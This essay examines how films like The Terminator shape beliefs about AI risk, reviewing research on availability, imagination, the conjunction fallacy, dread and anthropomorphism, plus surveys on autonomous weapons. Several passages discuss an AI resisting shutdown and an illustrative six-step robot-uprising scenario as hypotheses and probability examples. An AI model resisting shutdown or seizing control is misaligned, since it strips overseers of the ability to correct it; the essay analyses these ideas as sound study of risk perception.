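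A premise may seem credible because the audience has seen it in earlier films, and a scientist advising on a film can correct the details of a robot without asking whether anyone would build it. Film-makers also face few consequences for bad forecasts. They answer to audiences and critics, and Avin points out that neither group sees preparing people for the future as a main purpose of fiction.

Fiction is much more useful as a source of hypotheses, because a story can suggest a possibility nobody had considered. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on human extinction, Beard and Torres (2024) trace several serious ideas to literary writers. They find the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines in an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. Lord Byron reportedly wondered whether people might one day use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching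 comet. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one.

The successes are easy to remember, but Beard and Torres also mention a Jules Verne character who suspected that the world would end when an immense boiler blew up. A nineteenth-century reader could not tell from the books alone that Byron's idea deserved more attention than Verne's boiler, because judging that took astronomy and engineering.

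Writing a story can also improve an idea. One author of short fiction about AI, introducing a collection called *Stories* on the web forum LessWrong, values the form because it "forces concreteness". A forecaster can just predict that AI will transform work, but a novelist has to decide what a particular accountant does on Monday morning. If the novelist can't think of anything sensible, the forecast may have a gap. Readers can look for gaps too. *AI 2027 as Sci-Fi* treats a well-known scenario about the near future of AI as science fiction to find its underlying assumptions.

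*Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* (Finn, 2025) describes a project that separates storytelling from analysis. Fiction writers imagine possible near futures, and experts in science and policy write non-fiction responses about what those futures would mean. The experts can also examine whether the stories are plausible.

Other projects try to widen the range of stories. For *Stories for the Future 2024* (2025), Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, paired science-fiction film-makers with AI researchers and asked each pair to turn a research paper into a scene. The scene had to include AI, but it could not be about AI as a threat or whether AI is a person. This rule excludes killer robots, but unfortunately it also excludes every other danger from AI, including the dull ones that most need a good writer.

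*The Terminator* contains a hypothesis worth testing, that a computer with a job to do might resist people who try to switch it off. Researchers can test this with a program, a task and an off switch, without building a robot.

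## Why a vivid scenario seems likely

In arguing for good-story bias, Bostrom assumes that a scenario seems more likely to people once they have watched it play out. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen. They have tested these mostly on elections, illnesses and causes of death, so applying the results to killer robots is extrapolation. The main exception is the tendency to see minds in machines, which researchers have studied with AI itself.

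### Examples that come easily to mind

People who use the availability heuristic judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things tend to be easy to remember. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested it in a series of experiments with 877 people, reported in *Availability* (1973). The ease of finding examples generally matched how common things were, but other influences on memory led people into predictable mistakes.

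*The Availability Heuristic*, by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes an experiment that used lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. People who tried to recall the names remembered about 12 of the famous ones and 8 of the rest. Others had to say whether their list contained more men or more women, and 80 out of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In another experiment, more than two thirds of participants thought that R was more common as the first letter of an English word than as the third, though the reverse is true. Words that begin with R are easier to think of than words with R as their third letter.

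The letter experiment has held up. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2016 repeat in which about 2,900 people made the same mistake by a clear margin. A later refinement has been harder to replicate. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve struggled and rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, apparently because they relied on the feeling of difficulty rather than the number of examples. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports that this result did not appear in a nationally representative sample of 1,323 people or in a preregistered repeat, whose plan was fixed in advance. It estimates an average effect near zero after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. An earlier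 analysis of much the same research had found a moderate effect, so the dispute is partly about statistics.

If availability applies to robots, people who can easily picture the Terminator should overestimate the chance of a robot attack. Drezner makes a similar argument in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. There are few historical cases of a new technology threatening the whole world, he argues, so both experts and the public draw on fictional ones. He is surprised that they don't mention *The Terminator* more often. His argument is reasonable, but he doesn't test it.

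The standard evidence that vivid reports distort judgement comes from a 1978 American study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate the yearly deaths from each of 41 causes. People seemed to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and murder, and to underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. Newspapers had the same bias, reporting murders nearly ten times as often as suicides, though suicides were more common.

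*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed those figures together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media exaggerated dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates showed the same distortion only in the original American data. Across the three studies, people's estimates followed the number of cases they knew of among family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than the number they had come across in the media. The media cases in the Swiss study included deaths in films and novels. People seem able to remember a dramatic death and still discount it because of where they heard about it.

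This leaves two opposite predictions about robots. People who discount films and think of their own acquaintances will find no victims of robot attacks, and should consider such attacks very rare. But people may instead fall back on films, because they know of no real machine uprising, whereas they do know of real deaths from accidents and disease. Pachur's data cannot be used to test which prediction is right, because all 41 causes of death were real. Some evidence does suggest that television can shift beliefs about ordinary dangers. In an experiment by Karyn Riddle that Kitzmann and Mistele describe, students who frequently watched vivid, violent programmes gave higher estimates of crime and police misconduct.

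### Imagining the event

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely, even when people know they are making it up. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did.

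In a second experiment, 93 students imagined their university's football team having a good season or a bad one. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the record they predicted. In both experiments, Carroll also asked some students to explain how the imagined result had come about. Explaining it made no difference, which suggests that imagining the event was enough.

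*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to buy it.

Imagining an emotional scenario repeatedly can also make it seem more plausible. *Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) tested this with 30 students, who each imagined 90 pleasant, unpleasant and neutral future encounters involving people, places and objects they knew. The next day they imagined half of the encounters once more and the other half four more times, then rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5. Unpleasant encounters averaged 2.27 after one repetition and 2.77 after four, while pleasant ones averaged 2.47 and 2.81. The small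 rise for neutral encounters, from 2.66 to 2.79, could easily have been chance.

The students had begun by doubting the emotional events more than the neutral ones. After four repetitions, all three kinds seemed about equally plausible, so a quarrel seemed no more plausible than an uneventful chat. The researchers asked about plausibility rather than likelihood because they feared that likelihood ratings would all be close to the bottom of the scale. An event can therefore come to seem more plausible while people still think it improbable. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) came closer to measuring probability in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, where they found that repetition increased the belief that an uncertain event would happen.

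A frightening film shows its audience an emotional event in detail, and fans may replay it many times. If the results carry over, a robot attack should seem less strange to them than it did at first. But participants in these experiments mostly imagined everyday or personal events, and none imagined a robot attack. Watching someone else's scene may also affect people differently from inventing their own.

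In the disease study by Sherman and colleagues, when the symptoms of an illness were hard to picture, people who tried to imagine catching it thought it less likely. People may underestimate AI risks that are hard to picture for the same reason. Someone who tries to picture a flaw in a bank's lending software, and sees only an office with a computer in it, might conclude that nothing much could go wrong.

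Even asking about an event can make it seem more likely. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) note that people tend to overestimate the chance of an outcome once someone has specified it. They propose that the stated outcome brings to mind whatever supports it. Someone asked whether a superhuman AI would attack humanity will think of the AI's intelligence and possible motives, but may not think of the many ways the attack could fail or never begin. This may partly explain why so many Americans told YouGov that an alien invasion might end humanity.

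### The conjunction rule

However plausible a detail sounds, adding it to a prediction can never make the prediction more probable. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a detail to a scenario can't make it more probable. Every attack by robots with red eyes is also an attack by robots, so an attack by red-eyed robots is no more probable than an attack by robots of any kind.

People readily break the rule. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. That option fits the description better, but it can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller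 is a bank teller. Psychologists call judging probability by fit the representativeness heuristic.

To check whether the students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, the researchers asked another group to rate the probability of each statement separately, and 82% still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. Doctors made the same kind of error despite their expertise. When they ranked the symptoms that a patient was likely to have, on average 91% of their answers rated the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

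Other conditions do help, and people who have a reason to think carefully can often avoid the mistake. Only 56% of students made it when they chose which statement they would bet $10 on, and only 36% of graduate students with statistical training made it when they rated the statements. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that small payments reduced the error and that discussion reduced it dramatically, especially in groups of three. The Linda result has replicated, but researchers who repeated a similar problem about a man called James did not find the effect.

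The forecasting questions more closely resemble the killer robot scenario. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a possible flood the following year. They asked 115 people, mostly professional analysts, the other two questions below at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance of an outcome, and another estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause.

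| Outcome in 1983 | Alone | Cause added | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes it | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

Naming the invasion more than tripled the average estimate. No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them knowingly rated the longer story as more likely. Some who saw the shorter version may not have thought of Poland, in which case the longer version gave the other group useful information. But the shorter version covered every route to a break in relations, including an invasion. If its readers had considered those routes properly, they should have given the higher estimate.

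A motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. The finding that he had killed an employee seemed more likely when it said he did so to stop the employee from talking to the police. He could have killed for many other reasons, so the motive made the claim narrower. Skynet's motive may work similarly. "A computer starts a nuclear war because its operators try to switch it off" sounds more convincing than "a computer starts a nuclear war", though it cannot be more probable.

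No forecaster in these experiments considered AI, so applying the results to AI is also an extrapolation, but a fairly direct one, because predictions about AI often take the form of stories. In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

### A robot uprising in six steps

Suppose a robot uprising needs six things to happen in order, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

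| Step | Chance that the story has come true so far |
|---|---|
| Engineers build an AI that plans better than people do | 50% |
| The AI acquires an aim that conflicts with theirs | 25% |
| Its operators try to switch it off and fail | 12.5% |
| It takes control of factories | 6.3% |
| It uses them to build human-shaped robots | 3.1% |
| The robots hunt people down | 1.6% |

Each line after the first improves the story but halves its probability. By the sixth line, the story has an enemy, a motive, a setting and a chase, so it is much easier to picture, but its probability is only ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, which is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

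Anyone can make a prediction look absurd by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a low chance, so the individual figures matter. With a 90% chance at every step, the same story would have a chance of about 53%. The chance of each step must also be estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. An AI seizing a factory would seem less far-fetched if the AI already planned better than people and its operators had failed to switch it off.

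A low figure for this story also says little about the danger from AI in general. The AI could stop after the fourth step and use the factories to do harm in some other way, without building a single humanoid. Reaching that point has a chance of 6.3%, four times that of the full story. There may be entirely different routes as well. If there were 40 independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a chance of 1 in 64, the chance that at least one would happen is:

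1 − (63/64)⁴⁰ ≈ 47%

The chance of an AI catastrophe would then be close to even, though every particular story about it was improbable. The routes would probably overlap, which would lower the total. If all 40 began with somebody building a sufficiently capable AI, and that had an even chance of happening, the total would fall to about 36%. Nobody knows how many routes there are or how likely each one is, so neither total is an estimate of the real danger.

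Tversky and Kahneman warn that forecasters who rely on scenarios tend to make this mistake. A plan's success is easy to imagine because it is one story made of likely steps. But a careful plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and no single story represents them all. Someone who judges the danger from AI by the *Terminator* films can therefore overestimate the chance of the robot story and underestimate the chance of the broader danger.

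### Dread and feeling

People judge risk by more than the expected number of deaths. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they were. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. One group of these, which Slovic called "dread", combined terror, lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. Another covered how new and poorly understood a hazard was. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts on risk ranked it twentieth.

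Researchers in other countries have found similar patterns in average ratings, though the patterns predict an individual's judgement less well. The meaning of the ratings is also debatable, because asking "how risky is it?" does not show whether someone who ranks nuclear power first thinks an accident is likely, or thinks it is unlikely but especially terrible.

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, compares two hazards in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman 2016). One kills 50 people a year, scattered across a country. The other has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people at some point in the next decade. Both cause 50 deaths a year on average, but people will probably tolerate the first and not the second. Sandman believes that people usually think a risk is serious because it upsets them, rather than the other way round. This is his judgement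 after 40 years of practice, not an experimental result.

Slovic's related idea, the affect heuristic, is that people use their general good or bad feeling about something to judge its risks and benefits. In one experiment, he and his colleagues told people only about a technology's benefits, or only about its risks, then asked them to judge both. People told that the benefits were high often judged the risks to be lower, though they had learned nothing new about the risks.

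A killer robot has most of the qualities on Slovic's list. It is new, deadly, hard to control and unpleasant to think about, so people are likely to dread it, though dread need not make them think it more likely. The affect heuristic can also have the opposite effect, since someone who finds a chatbot useful every day may feel good about AI and judge all its risks to be low. Sandman suggests that the expected benefits of AI make people reluctant to consider an AI takeover, but he does not test this.

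### False facts from stories

Viewers may reject a film's plot and still absorb its background details. The psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues gave people short stories containing statements about the real world, some of them false. A character might mention in passing that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. On a later general-knowledge quiz, people who had read a false statement were more likely to give it as their answer, and sometimes they believed they had known it before the experiment.

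Marsh found the effect in several experiments, including some that used well-known facts. A general warning that stories may contain errors helped little. Readers did better when they had to check each sentence for mistakes as they read, but few people do this when reading for pleasure. Narrative transportation, the state of being absorbed in a story, may partly explain the effect.

If this applies to robot films, viewers are more likely to pick up mistaken ideas about how machines work than to believe the plot. A viewer of *The Terminator* might come away believing that computers become self-aware at a particular moment, that a machine must be self-aware to be dangerous, or that a dangerous AI would have a body. The characters treat these ideas as background, so the audience has little reason to question them. Marsh's stories and quiz dealt with settled facts, such as the names of capitals,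 so her experiments do not show whether people learn ideas about AI from films in the same way.

### Seeing minds in machines

People read intentions into almost anything that moves as though it had a purpose. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or hid. Giving human qualities to other things is called anthropomorphism. A robot with a face and two arms has far more features that can prompt it than a triangle does.

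There is direct evidence about AI. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), 254 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. Some read that Corion could switch itself on and choose its own goals. In one example, it turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, stopped its calculations and read about wind instead. The others read that Corion could do none of this.

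People rated the independent Corion as having much more of a mind, by about 28 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Reading a few sentences about this version of the invented assistant also made them agree slightly more strongly that AI in general may harm people, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

In a second experiment, with 256 other people, the descriptions were about senses and feelings. When Corion was described as able to enjoy the breeze, people again saw much more of a mind in it and thought AI slightly more harmful. They also rated it 37 points higher for independence, though the text was about what it felt. People seem to assume that a machine with feelings will make its own decisions. Similarly, in many films a computer "wakes up" and at once starts disobeying. Across the paper's four experiments, describing an AI as independent raised the sense of threat more than describing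 it as sentient, which had inconsistent effects.

These experiments support only part of the argument about killer robots. They show that ideas about a machine's mind can make AI seem more threatening. They did not vary the machine's shape, and the questions about harm did not mention physical attacks. A human shape probably encourages people to look for human motives such as hatred or revenge. If so, it could distract them from cases like Bostrom's calculating machine, which kills without any such motive.

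### Dismissing a danger because it resembles a film

A real danger can also seem unlikely because it resembles a film. Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided people concerned about AI safety into those who raise problems that might be addressed, such as biased content, and those who "saw Terminator too many times". Some people may have gotten their fears from films, but that doesn't show that they are wrong.

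Such a dismissal is similar to the reasoning about Linda. People conclude that the danger is improbable because it resembles a film plot and film plots rarely come true. They are judging probability by resemblance and ignoring any other evidence. In the 1998 films *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*, astronauts try to blow up an object on course for the Earth. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and NASA tracks them. The films are no reason to expect a collision next year or to stop tracking asteroids.

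The conjunction rule also shows why it is a mistake to dismiss part of the *Terminator* story because the whole story is improbable. "An AI resists being switched off" is one part of the story, so it must be at least as probable as the whole. In the six-step example, the chance that the operators have failed to switch the AI off is eight times the chance that robots end up hunting people. Someone who gives the full story a chance of one in a million has not shown that this part is unlikely. To dismiss it, they would need evidence about how AI systems behave when people try to stop them.

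Sandman describes other reasons why people brush off extreme dangers. They tend to overestimate the likelihood of unlikely catastrophes but treat extremely unlikely ones as impossible. Anyone who warns of the end of the world also risks looking like the bearded man on the pavement with a hand-written sign. Some people may find the thought too frightening to bear, and others may think they can do nothing about it. A warning about AI can provoke all of these reactions, and a picture of the Terminator beside it makes it easier to compare the person giving the warning to the man with the sign.

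## Whether science fiction changes opinions about AI

Critics of killer-robot films usually assume that the films change minds. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* quotes AI researcher Timnit Gebru as saying that pop culture has "this huge power to shape peoples' thinking". Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, has argued in the *New York Times* that stories about rogue machines influence decisions about how real AI should work.

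To test whether science fiction changes opinions about AI, a researcher would ideally recruit a few thousand people, randomly assign them to watch *The Terminator* or something else, and ask them all some weeks later what they expect from AI. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the film. The closest experiment to this showed a small audience a much friendlier robot.

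### Watching a robot film

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues report an experiment with 56 students. They assigned 29 to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the humanoid robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched a film about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Afterwards everyone answered questions about human-like robots that care for old people.

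Students who had seen the robot had a much clearer idea of what such machines might do. They scored one point higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was almost the same two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use one, averaging 0.16 points higher straight after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later. Either difference could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the true effect straight after the film could plausibly have been anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds.

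The researchers put more weight on an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that using them fitted their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Together, these links give an estimated rise of 0.30 points in willingness. However, the researchers assigned only the film at random. The later links are correlations, and a student who already liked robots might well have scored highly on all the questions. The direct comparison between the two audiences is better evidence, and it shows that the film gave students a clearer idea of the robots but did not clearly make them more willing to use one. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a new machine may also give people reasons to dislike it.

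The researchers also say that a film about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect. Two of them had earlier found that people who read a short story about a robot thought it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it. Most experiments with human-like robots have used friendly ones. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* reports that videos and short written scenes reduced negative attitudes to service robots by 0.41 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion into the most favourable third. A human shape evidently doesn't frighten people in every story, but these studies can't show how much a murderous robot would.

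Most experiments with frightening fiction have dealt with subjects other than AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories, which made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, although many critics had supposed they would.

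A futuristic setting may also weaken a story's influence. Appel and colleagues describe experiments, similar to Marsh's, in which people relied less on information from fantastical stories than on information from stories set in everyday life. Perhaps people are more likely to keep a story's facts separate from their own knowledge when it includes a spaceship or a time traveller.

Recent experiments on AI risk have tended to use short texts, which are much cheaper to test than films. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, one group read articles about severe, large-scale dangers from AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a comparison of short narratives. The most compelling was a hypothetical story about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. So an invented story can hold people's attention,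 but people can find a story compelling without expecting it to happen.

### The "killer robots" label

In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published the best-known experiment on killer robots and public opinion, *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?*, which they summarise on the politics website Good Authority. Without showing any films, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots.

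Young and Carpenter tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's opinions. They also asked half the sample about films before asking about weapons, and the other half afterwards. Asking about films first is a form of priming, bringing something to mind so that it may influence a later answer.

Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had similarly found that support for a ban campaign did not depend on whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it in plainer words. These results suggest that the public dislikes the weapons just as much without the phrase "killer robots", which opponents of a ban accuse campaigners of using to frighten people.

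A small effect is still possible. With about 500 people in each half and opinion fairly evenly divided, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about six percentage points between the halves, so a three-point increase in opposition from priming would probably have gone unnoticed.

A more basic difficulty is that by 2018, Americans had been watching *Terminator* films for over thirty years. The experiment compared people whom the researchers had just reminded of science fiction with people who knew it equally well but got no reminder. We can therefore learn little from it about what Americans would think of autonomous weapons if no one had ever made such films.

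However, opinion on these weapons can change. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reports in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary. People may respond more to a reason for having a weapon than to its nickname.

Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers. The summary calls it strong but gives no figures, so it could be a few percentage points or a large gap.

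The study did not randomly assign people to be fans, so the films may not have caused the fans' opposition. The order of the questions was random, so the extra opposition after the film questions is better evidence that thinking about science fiction affected some fans' answers. But devoted fans were a small part of the sample, and small groups often produce striking results by chance, so a repeat with a thousand fans would be more convincing.

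The researchers also let people explain their views in their own words, and few mentioned science fiction. Respondents raised moral, philosophical and tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans' opposition has more to do with the weapons themselves than with scaremongering. Their conclusion seems right about the campaign's language but less certain about films, since people can forget where they first came across an idea.

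### Viewers and their tastes

One experiment can't measure the effect of hundreds of hours of television. Cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in the 1970s, is the idea that long exposure to the same messages gradually shapes what people believe about the world. They were mainly interested in television as a whole, but later researchers have looked at particular genres, reasoning that viewers learn different lessons from crime dramas than from science fiction.

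Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, could help explain any effect science fiction has on opinions about AI. An absorbed viewer may argue with the story less and feel its events more strongly. Absorbing stories are also enjoyable, so the viewer goes back for more.

In February 2024, researchers tested both ideas in an online survey of 1,015 American adults. They asked about two hypothetical technologies, mind uploading (copying a person's mind to a computer) and terraforming (making other planets habitable). People said how often they watched science fiction, how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt in it, and how closely they followed science and technology news. They also said whether they supported developing each technology and how likely they thought it was.

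The table shows the estimated difference in opinion for each one-point rise in viewing, immersion or news use. The researchers scored these three measures from 0 to 3, support from 0 to 4 and likelihood from 0 to 3. The viewing figures include any indirect link through immersion.

| Opinion | Watching science fiction | Immersion in it | Following science news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading | 0.31 | No clear link | 0.42 |
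| Support for terraforming | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Mind uploading is likely | No clear link | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Terraforming is likely | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

Science-fiction viewers were more favourable to both technologies, but viewing was only weakly linked to how likely people thought the technologies were. Someone who watched science fiction nearly every day would score only about a quarter of a point higher on the likelihood of terraforming than someone who hardly ever watched it. All four opinions were more strongly linked to science news than to science-fiction viewing. Total time spent watching television and films did not correlate significantly with any of the four, which counts against the original, broad version of cultivation theory in this case.

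The immersion figures are harder to interpret. The researchers gave a score of zero to everyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month, without asking how immersed they felt. Someone who watched one science-fiction film a year and was absorbed in it would score the same as someone who was bored by it. The score therefore mixes how immersed people feel with how often they watch.

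More importantly, people choose what to watch. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half love gadgets. Of the gadget lovers, 80% watch science fiction and 70% support a new technology. Of the others, 20% watch it and 30% support the technology. If films have no effect on anyone's opinion, 310 of the 500 viewers (62%) will support the technology, compared with 190 of the 500 non-viewers (38%). Viewers are 24 points more favourable only because gadget lovers are more likely to watch science fiction.

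Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who are similar in other ways. The 2024 survey adjusted for age, politics, religion, education and several other characteristics. It did not measure whether people liked new technology before they started watching science fiction, although interest in science news may capture some of that. The researchers acknowledge that influence could run in either direction. Surveying the same people twice helps because it shows whose opinions have changed. One American survey that did so found that news use predicted later changes in attitudes to AI.

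In other American surveys, frequent viewers of science fiction have been more favourable to AI, gene editing, therapeutic cloning and robotic space probes. This counts against the view that the genre simply teaches people to fear machines. It may attract people who already like technology, or make inventions seem exciting even when the plot goes badly for the characters. Its effects could also depend on the topic. A fan might welcome a household robot but oppose giving one a gun, so these surveys don't necessarily contradict Young and Carpenter's.

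### A disaster film that worried its audience

Climate research offers clearer evidence that one film can change its viewers' opinions. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming disrupts the ocean currents and causes an ice age across much of the northern hemisphere within days. Scientists were worried about abrupt changes to the currents, but the film's ice age arrives absurdly fast.

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies how people perceive climate risks, surveyed Americans after the release of *The Day After Tomorrow*. Viewers were more worried about global warming than non-viewers and thought its effects more likely. He controlled for differences in politics and background, but people had chosen whether to see the film, so viewers may already have been more concerned. Only about one American adult in ten had seen it in a cinema. If a film raises the share of people who are worried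 by ten percentage points among a tenth of the population, the national share rises by just one point.

In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema audiences before and after they watched *The Day After Tomorrow*. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change but thought extreme events caused by it were less likely. Perhaps seeing a frozen city in a film made them associate such events with fiction. A robot film could have the same mixed effect, making people uneasy about AI while making the disaster it shows seem too far-fetched to expect. We can't assume that it does, though, because heatwaves are much more familiar than machine uprisings.

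### What people say influenced them

Researchers can also ask people whether films have influenced them. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) did this in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveying a little over 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States. The survey ran in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

Researchers asked people whether portrayals of AI weapons in popular culture had influenced their views on whether to regulate real ones. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France. In Japan, 51% were unsure. The paper's conclusion describes most French respondents as influenced too, although 39% is well short of a majority.

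These figures are weak evidence of influence. People often don't know why they hold an opinion, and nobody can compare their present views with the ones they would have held without seeing a film. Earlier questions may also have encouraged people to say yes to the one about regulation, because they described several kinds of story about AI in war and asked which had influenced people's thinking most. The word "influenced" is also vague. A film might have persuaded one person that AI weapons need strict rules and another that a heroic robot soldier would be useful.

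When Bode and colleagues asked people to explain their answers, half of the Indian respondents and 76% of the Japanese respondents said they didn't know. Another 15% of the Indians gave unusable replies, including text pasted from websites and some that seemed to come from an AI. That leaves at most 35% of Indians who gave a usable explanation, so at least 22% said that popular culture had influenced them but gave no usable explanation of how.

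Some of the explanations are specific enough to be convincing, though. A French respondent said that *Real Humans*, a Swedish television series about human-like robots, had made clear the difficulties of a new kind of intelligence and the need for laws. But most people who supported regulation didn't mention popular culture, and the researchers say they can't judge how far it affects attitudes.

Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator may be less influential than people assume. In open-ended answers, many respondents worried about bad people using AI weapons or the weapons malfunctioning. The story respondents most often named as an influence was about AI producing smarter and more capable weapons. A machine uprising came second, except in Japan.

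Longer interviews show more about how people use films when they think about the future. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. They first asked the students to imagine very good and very bad futures with AI and robots, however unlikely, and then asked separately what they expected.

Many students thought first of *The Terminator* when they imagined a bad future, and others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third used a title as shorthand, assuming that the interviewer would know what it meant. One student just said "Like the Matrix!" when asked about a distant negative future. The students found good futures much harder to describe and tended to offer short, general hopes, such as better healthcare.

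The students mostly did not treat the films as forecasts, but they thought milder or altered versions of the problems might happen. The films seem to have given these students images for a discussion more than beliefs about what is likely. This fits the survey evidence that people seldom mention robots when they describe AI, since these students had been asked to imagine something terrible.

Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, so even people who don't care for the genre can use its images. But the researchers interviewed nobody who had grown up without those images, so they can't tell how much harder such a person would find it to imagine a bad future. The difficulty of imagining good futures may not come from films, because a disaster is often easier to describe than a society that works well, whatever people have watched.

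### Campaigners

Even without shifting public opinion, a film could matter by changing the views of a few hundred campaigners, officials and politicians, who have far more influence on weapons policy than the average viewer. That change would barely show up in a national survey.

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed their main events. Such research can show how campaigners choose their references and what effect they think those references have, but not what the campaign would have achieved had science fiction not existed.

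The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used films to promote its message. In 2014, its coordinator, Mary Wareham, published an article on its website called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", about the film series in which a company turns a dying policeman into a cyborg. Carpenter found that the "killer robots" label did not change public opinion but did seem to affect media coverage, which could still help the campaign if it led editors to run the story.

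Supporters of autonomous weapons can also use the same films to make their case. In *Terminator 2*, a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy, obeys his orders and uses force with superhuman precision. Bode and colleagues point out that this is a hopeful picture of a military robot. Supporters could cite it as an example of a machine that follows human commands and avoids killing bystanders.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, is struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence the debate. In a passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, he wonders whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the films. Scharre has heard many arguments about these weapons, so his impression deserves some weight. But people may mention *The Terminator* because it is a convenient example of a worry they already had.

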